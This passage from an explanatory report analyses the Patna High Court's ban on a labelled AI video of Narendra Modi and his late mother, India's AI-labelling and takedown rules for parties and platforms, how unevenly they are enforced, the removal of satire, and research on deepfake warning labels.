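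The Delhi ruling on the Rajput film supports the same conclusion. Justice Hari Shankar thought damages were the proper remedy even for a defamatory film, and that it was too late to stop one that thousands of people had already seen. The Bihar clip, too, had reached millions before the judges ruled.

In the court's favour, the video was spreading quickly during a period of mourning rites, and damages would not undo any hurt to the family. The judges could also point to *Allahabadia*, in which the Supreme Court temporarily barred a man from broadcasting. But that ban was a condition of the protection from arrest he had requested, whereas the Congress had not asked the court for anything.

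A temporary ban imposed during an election campaign can easily last until the vote is over, though the judges presumably thought a four-week pause would do little harm. At the October hearing they postponed the case until 12 November. Bihar voted on 6 and 11 November, so the Congress's next scheduled chance to defend the clip came a day too late for it to influence voters.

As a milder step, the court could have given the Congress and the platforms a day or two to reply and required a larger AI label on the clip in the meantime. That would have dealt with any risk of deception, but not with the complaint that the party should not have depicted Heeraben at all.

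### The warning to Meta

When the case came back on 15 October, Kumar told the judges that Facebook and Instagram were still hosting the clip. The judges warned Meta that they would start contempt proceedings on their own initiative if it was disobeying the September order and did not correct this, according to *Meta Assures Deletion Of AI-Video Of PM Modi's Mother Within 48 Hours* (Upadhyay, 2025). They did not find Meta in contempt.

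Mukul Rohatgi, appearing for Meta, promised that the company would remove the video within 48 hours of receiving its web address. The judges recorded the promise and gave Singh two days to send the addresses to Meta, Google and X and to give the pen drive to the respondents' lawyers. The judges had first asked for the pen drive four weeks earlier.

Meta's answer was reasonable. A platform can often detect exact copies of a video automatically, but cropped or re-edited versions are harder to find, and some posts containing the clip would have been news reports about the row. The September order, as quoted, made no exception for journalism and identified no particular post. Meta asked for web addresses, which left Singh to identify the copies he wanted removed. That is workable, but it gives a private petitioner a lot of influence over what is taken down, unless the court or the platform checks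 his list.

The judges also allowed the respondents to file objections before the November hearing. Bajanthri retired on 22 October, so another judge had to take his place. It is unclear what happened on 12 November, or whether the court has since decided any of the constitutional points it left for later.

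## How does India police AI in political campaigns, and are the rules applied evenly?

India has two sets of rules on AI-made campaign material. The Election Commission's advisories cover what political parties may publish. The Information Technology (IT) Rules set out what platforms must do to keep their "safe harbour", their legal protection from liability for users' posts. When the Bihar Congress posted its video, only the advisories required a label on AI content, and the party seems to have complied.

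### The rules for parties

On 6 May 2024, during a general election, the Election Commission of India told parties not to publish or circulate deepfake audio or video. It also told them to avoid content derogatory to women, remove offending material within three hours of learning about it, and warn whoever in the party was responsible (*ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms*, 2024). The press note did not mention labels for AI content.

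The Commission's note did not define a deepfake either. If the Commission meant every realistic fake, the dream clip broke the rule. It probably meant something narrower, because the note warns against deepfakes "that distort information or propagate misinformation", and in its next advisory the Commission assumed that parties would keep using AI openly.

That advisory came on 16 January 2025, days after the Delhi Police opened a case against the Aam Aadmi Party (AAP) over AI videos, as Joy reported in Deccan Herald. In it, the Election Commission told parties to label AI material with words such as "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" or "Synthetic Content", according to The Pioneer's *EC issues advisory on use of AI in poll campaigning* (2025). The advisory set no minimum size for the label.

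Both advisories predate the dream clip, and its "AI GENERATED" mark nearly matches the first wording the Commission suggested. The BJP could still have invoked the ban on content derogatory to women, although Heeraben comes off better in the video's argument. The Commission had also not yet announced the Bihar election. Its Model Code of Conduct, the rulebook for parties during campaigns, takes effect only when an election is announced, so the Congress could have argued that there was no campaign yet to police. Once the campaign began, the Commission reminded Bihar's parties to label AI content and said it was watching social media closely, The Tribune reported.

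On 24 October, less than two weeks before voting began, the Commission tightened the rules. Labels must now cover at least a tenth of the visible area, and in videos they must appear in a band at the top of the screen. According to NDTV, parties must also name the maker in the caption or the file's metadata and keep internal records of who made each item and when. Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns* (2025) reported that these rules apply to all later elections until further orders.

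The clip would probably fail this test. Its caption didn't name the maker, and its two-word label is unlikely to cover a tenth of the picture. The record-keeping rule might have been more useful than a bigger label, because an accurate log would have shown who made the clip and who posted it.

The October advisory also bars content that misrepresents someone's identity, appearance or voice without consent and in a way likely to mislead voters, according to Lokmat Times. Modi's late mother, Heeraben, could not consent, but a labelled dream sequence would mislead hardly anyone, so the clip would be allowed under this rule. The Commission's explanation for the advisory was broader. It said that AI depictions of leaders giving "electorally sensitive messages" were contaminating the level playing field, ThePrint reported. Taken literally, that objection would apply to the clip however large its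 label.

The three-hour removal duty covers only material on "official party handles". It does not apply to supporters' accounts, or to the unwatermarked AI speeches by Modi that Rizwan and Srivastava found a consultant was sending to voters on WhatsApp.

### The rules for platforms

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued its rules on synthetic media on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. The rules cover audio or video made or altered by computer that "appears to be real, authentic or true" and shows a person or event in a way that viewers are likely to find indistinguishable from reality.

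According to Nanda (2026) in *Regulating Artificially Generated Media*, India's rules require platforms to try to block AI-generated material that misrepresents a person's words or actions "in a manner that is likely to deceive", along with sexual abuse material, forged documents and other harmful content. Platforms may carry other AI-generated material if it has a clear label and permanent metadata. Large platforms must also ask uploaders whether a post is AI-made and check the answer.

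The ministry's draft rules would have required a label covering a tenth of the content. WITNESS (2025), a human rights group that works on video evidence, criticised the labelling scheme and asked for an approach that protected satire. The final rules set no fixed label size, so a party's video faces a stricter labelling standard than an ordinary user's.

It is debatable whether the dream clip counts as synthetic media under these rules. Its figures look real, but ministry guidance quoted by ThePrint limits the definition to content likely to be indistinguishable from a real person or event, and few people would mistake a dream for news footage. If the clip counts, it should still stay out of the banned category because it is labelled and obviously fictional. An official who disagreed could cite the ministry's FAQ, reproduced in MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, which lists "deepfakes showing persons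 making statements they never made" as deceptive impersonation. Nanda fears that platforms, short of time and relying on automated filters, will remove satire to be safe.

Officials would not have to prove that the clip was synthetic or deceptive to get it removed. Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) describes two ways the government can have posts removed. Under section 69A of the IT Act, it can order a platform to block content on grounds such as national security and public order, which hardly apply to a joke about Modi's mother. Under section 79, officials notify a platform that a post is unlawful, and the platform risks losing its safe harbour if it leaves the post up. The grounds for such a notice include defamation (SCC Online, 2026).

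The February rules cut the time for complying with these notices from 36 hours to three. According to the ministry's FAQ, a notice must give reasons and come from an officer of at least the rank of deputy inspector general, a senior police rank.

Under today's rules, an officer could have the clip removed without going to court by asserting that it defamed Modi. X could refuse, but it would risk being held liable for the post. Modi, or someone acting for him, could also complain to X that the clip impersonated him, and X would have two hours to act. Both procedures already existed in September 2025 but were slower.

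Officials send many of their notices through Sahyog, a portal set up by the home ministry's cybercrime centre. X challenged the system in the Karnataka High Court and lost on 24 September 2025, a week after the Patna order. The government added some safeguards that November. According to Digital India, an official site, these would make removals transparent and proportionate.

In August 2026 the ministry was considering a rule to make platforms follow its advisories, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). Its latest advisory, which Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported on 2 December, asks platforms to show users the government notices against their posts. The advisory does not cover orders under section 69A.

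### Who faces action?

| Material | Who was shown | Label? | Who complained | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMK event, January 2024 | M. Karunanidhi, the party's late leader | Openly artificial | Nobody, apparently | Nothing, apparently |
| AAP posts, January 2025 | Modi and Amit Shah | Unclear | The BJP | Delhi Police FIR |
| Bihar Congress clip, September 2025 | Modi and his late mother | Yes | A BJP official and a Patna lawyer | Delhi Police FIR and a High Court ban |
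| Assam BJP video, September 2025 | Muslims taking over the state | Unclear | The Congress and others | Supreme Court asked for responses |
| Posts about Raghav Chadha, 2026 | Chadha, an MP | Unclear | Apparently Chadha | Delhi High Court ordered some removed |
| Videos on Facebook and Instagram, 2026 | Modi | Unclear | Unclear | Hyderabad police FIR against Meta's India head |
| Altered speech, November 2026 | BJP president Nitin Nabin | No, according to the BJP | The BJP | Delhi Police FIR |

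Three of these cases, all involving AI material about BJP leaders, went to the Delhi Police, who answer to Shah's home ministry. The AAP called the allegations against it politically driven, according to BOOM's *ECI Mandates Labels for AI-Generated Campaign Content*. The police moved quickly. Millennium Post reported the AAP case the day after the second disputed post. IANS's *Delhi Police lodge case over AI-generated video of BJP chief Nitin Nabin* (2026) reported that a BJP delegation complained about the Nabin video on 23 November 2026 and that the police had registered an FIR by the next afternoon.

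The pattern is consistent with both a partisan police force and one that registers every complaint of this kind. Distinguishing between them would require knowing how the same force treats opposition complaints about AI videos, and none of these cases involves such a complaint.

The Hyderabad case is hard to describe as the BJP using its own police, because the Congress has governed Telangana, the state around Hyderabad, since December 2023. The state's police opened a case over fakes of Modi, a BJP prime minister, and named Meta's India head, Arun Shrinivas, and several users, according to Free Press Journal's *PM Modi AI Deepfake Row*. The investigation was at an early stage, and a state government does not choose every case its police take up.

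The most uncomfortable comparison for the courts is the video that the Assam BJP posted five days after the dream clip. It showed an imagined Assam without the BJP, where Muslims had taken over the airport, the tea gardens and other public places. In early October the Supreme Court asked for responses to a petition for the video's removal, but didn't order it taken down in the meantime. The Patna judges had banned the Congress's clip within days of receiving a petition, partly because they thought it humiliated "a sizeable class of persons". That description fits the Assam video much better. Different judges in different courts handled the two cases, so the contrast doesn't prove bias, but it shows how much can depend on which court hears a petition.

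The Chadha order was more careful than the Patna one. The Delhi High Court found some posts defamatory and others legitimate criticism, and left the final decision for later, according to OECD's *Delhi High Court Orders Removal of AI-Generated Deepfake Content*, an AI-written summary. If that is accurate, the judges assessed each post's effect on Chadha's reputation. The Patna judges had only one clip, but they could have assessed it the same way.

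Parties have also used AI likenesses of dead people without apparent trouble. In January 2024 an AI version of Karunanidhi, a former chief minister of Tamil Nadu who died in 2018, appeared on a screen at a book launch. It praised the leadership of his son, M. K. Stalin, who by then led both the party and the state, so the party's interests matched the family's. National Herald's *Transparency on AI use in poll campaigns* notes that a year later the AAP released an AI video in which B. R. Ambedkar, the chief drafter of India's constitution, blesses its leader, Arvind Kejriwal. Ambedkar died in 1956, more than half a century before the party existed. Both videos are as objectionable as the dream clip if using a dead person's likeness without that person's consent is wrong in itself, but the dream clip is the only clear case if the wrong lies in hurting the family.

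### Fraud and ridicule

Supporters of fast removal have a good argument about deception, since a fake speech can spread widely in an afternoon and a correction a week later may miss most of the people who saw it. Harsh Malhotra, the BJP's leader in Delhi, said of the Nabin video that freedom of expression could not justify fabricating a politician's speech and passing it off as genuine. That is right, and by the same standard the dream clip is acceptable, because the Congress did not present it as genuine.

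Others would go further and remove realistic likenesses even when they are labelled. They argue that people should control how their face and voice are used, and that a disclaimer does not make it fair to use them without permission. This is the best argument against the dream clip, but a rule based on it would also cover much ordinary mockery unless the law made an exception for satire.

Critics say officials already use the removal powers to protect Modi from ridicule. The digital rights group SFLC.in has collected examples in *Shrinking Digital Space for Humor, Satire, Parody, Sarcasm, and Irony in India*. A reel by the comedian Pulkit Mani imitating how Modi greets foreign leaders drew around 16 million views before Instagram withheld it in India. Cartoons by Satish Acharya also disappeared. A student's parody song about unemployment disappeared after a government notice under section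 79.

In March 2026, X blocked Prateek Sharma's whole satirical account, Dr Nimo Yadav, at the government's request, and Sharma went to court. One of his posts read "Elect a clown, expect a circus." A government lawyer said the posts portrayed Modi in "bad taste", according to NPR's *India cracks down on satirists* (Khandekar, 2026). The Delhi High Court restored the account in April but kept the disputed posts blocked.

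These examples damage the government because they have so little to do with deception. Nobody could mistake a drawing, an impressionist or a written joke for a recording of Modi. The constitution also doesn't list bad taste as a ground for restricting speech, although officials might try to present it as a matter of decency, which is listed.

However, SFLC.in gathered cases of blocked satire and did not count how much mockery of Modi stays online or how often officials remove mockery of his opponents. Creators often cannot tell who got a post removed, since platforms also act on copyright claims and mass reporting. The evidence shows that the powers have been used against harmless jokes about the Prime Minister, but not how much better protected he is than his rivals.

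Facebook has also wrongly restricted Modi. In the summer of 2026 it blocked a selfie video in which he addressed young people, then restored it within hours. Meta apologised, and the IT ministry summoned the company's global head of public policy. The student, by contrast, reportedly had no warning and no chance to object before her reels became inaccessible. If platforms expect such different consequences, they have a reason to be more careful with the Prime Minister's posts than with hers.

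The three-hour deadline makes this worse. Akash Karmakar, a technology lawyer, told Khandekar that the chance of getting a court to stop even the most perverse order in that time was "0.00%". A satirist can sue afterwards, but that helps little in the last days of a campaign. Three hours is defensible for a forged speech on the eve of a vote, but for a labelled sketch, requiring a larger label and giving the maker a few days to respond would do less damage.

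### Do labels work?

The case for labels depends on people discounting what they know to be fake. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky tested this in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), using three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or another wrong, in some cases after reading a warning that the video was fake. They then answered questions about the person's guilt. Most people still relied on the confession after an explicit warning, including some who said they believed the warning. The researchers could not rule out that the way they framed the task encouraged this.

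The finding matters here because the dream clip contains a joke confession to vote theft. But the participants were judging a stranger they knew little else about, whereas Indian voters have watched Modi for decades. Most had presumably made up their minds about him and about vote theft before they saw the clip. The experiments still suggest that labels limit a video's influence less than regulators hope. That is a poor reason to ban labelled satire, because cartoons and attack advertisements also influence people who know what they are looking at.

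### The election

The NDA won 202 of the 243 seats when Bihar's votes were counted on 14 November 2025. The BJP took 89 of them and the JD(U) 85. The RJD fell to 25 seats, and the Congress fell from 19 in 2020 to six.

The election result is weak evidence that the video backfired, because it would look much the same whether the video lost the Congress a few votes, won it a few or made no difference. RJD leaders had feared in September that it would backfire, and the higher turnout among women, about 72 per cent against 63 per cent for men, could suggest that it put them off the Congress. But that month the state had also begun paying 10,000 rupees each to millions of women under a new employment scheme, which Modi launched. The opposition parties also quarrelled over seats, and by polling day the video was eight weeks old.

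Rizwan and Srivastava's research on AI in the campaign cannot show whether the dream video influenced voters, because they published it before the video appeared. The video's view count on X does not show this either, because it includes repeat viewings and people who could not vote in Bihar. To measure an effect, researchers would have had to show the clip to some randomly chosen voters and not to others, or interview the same voters before and after they saw it.
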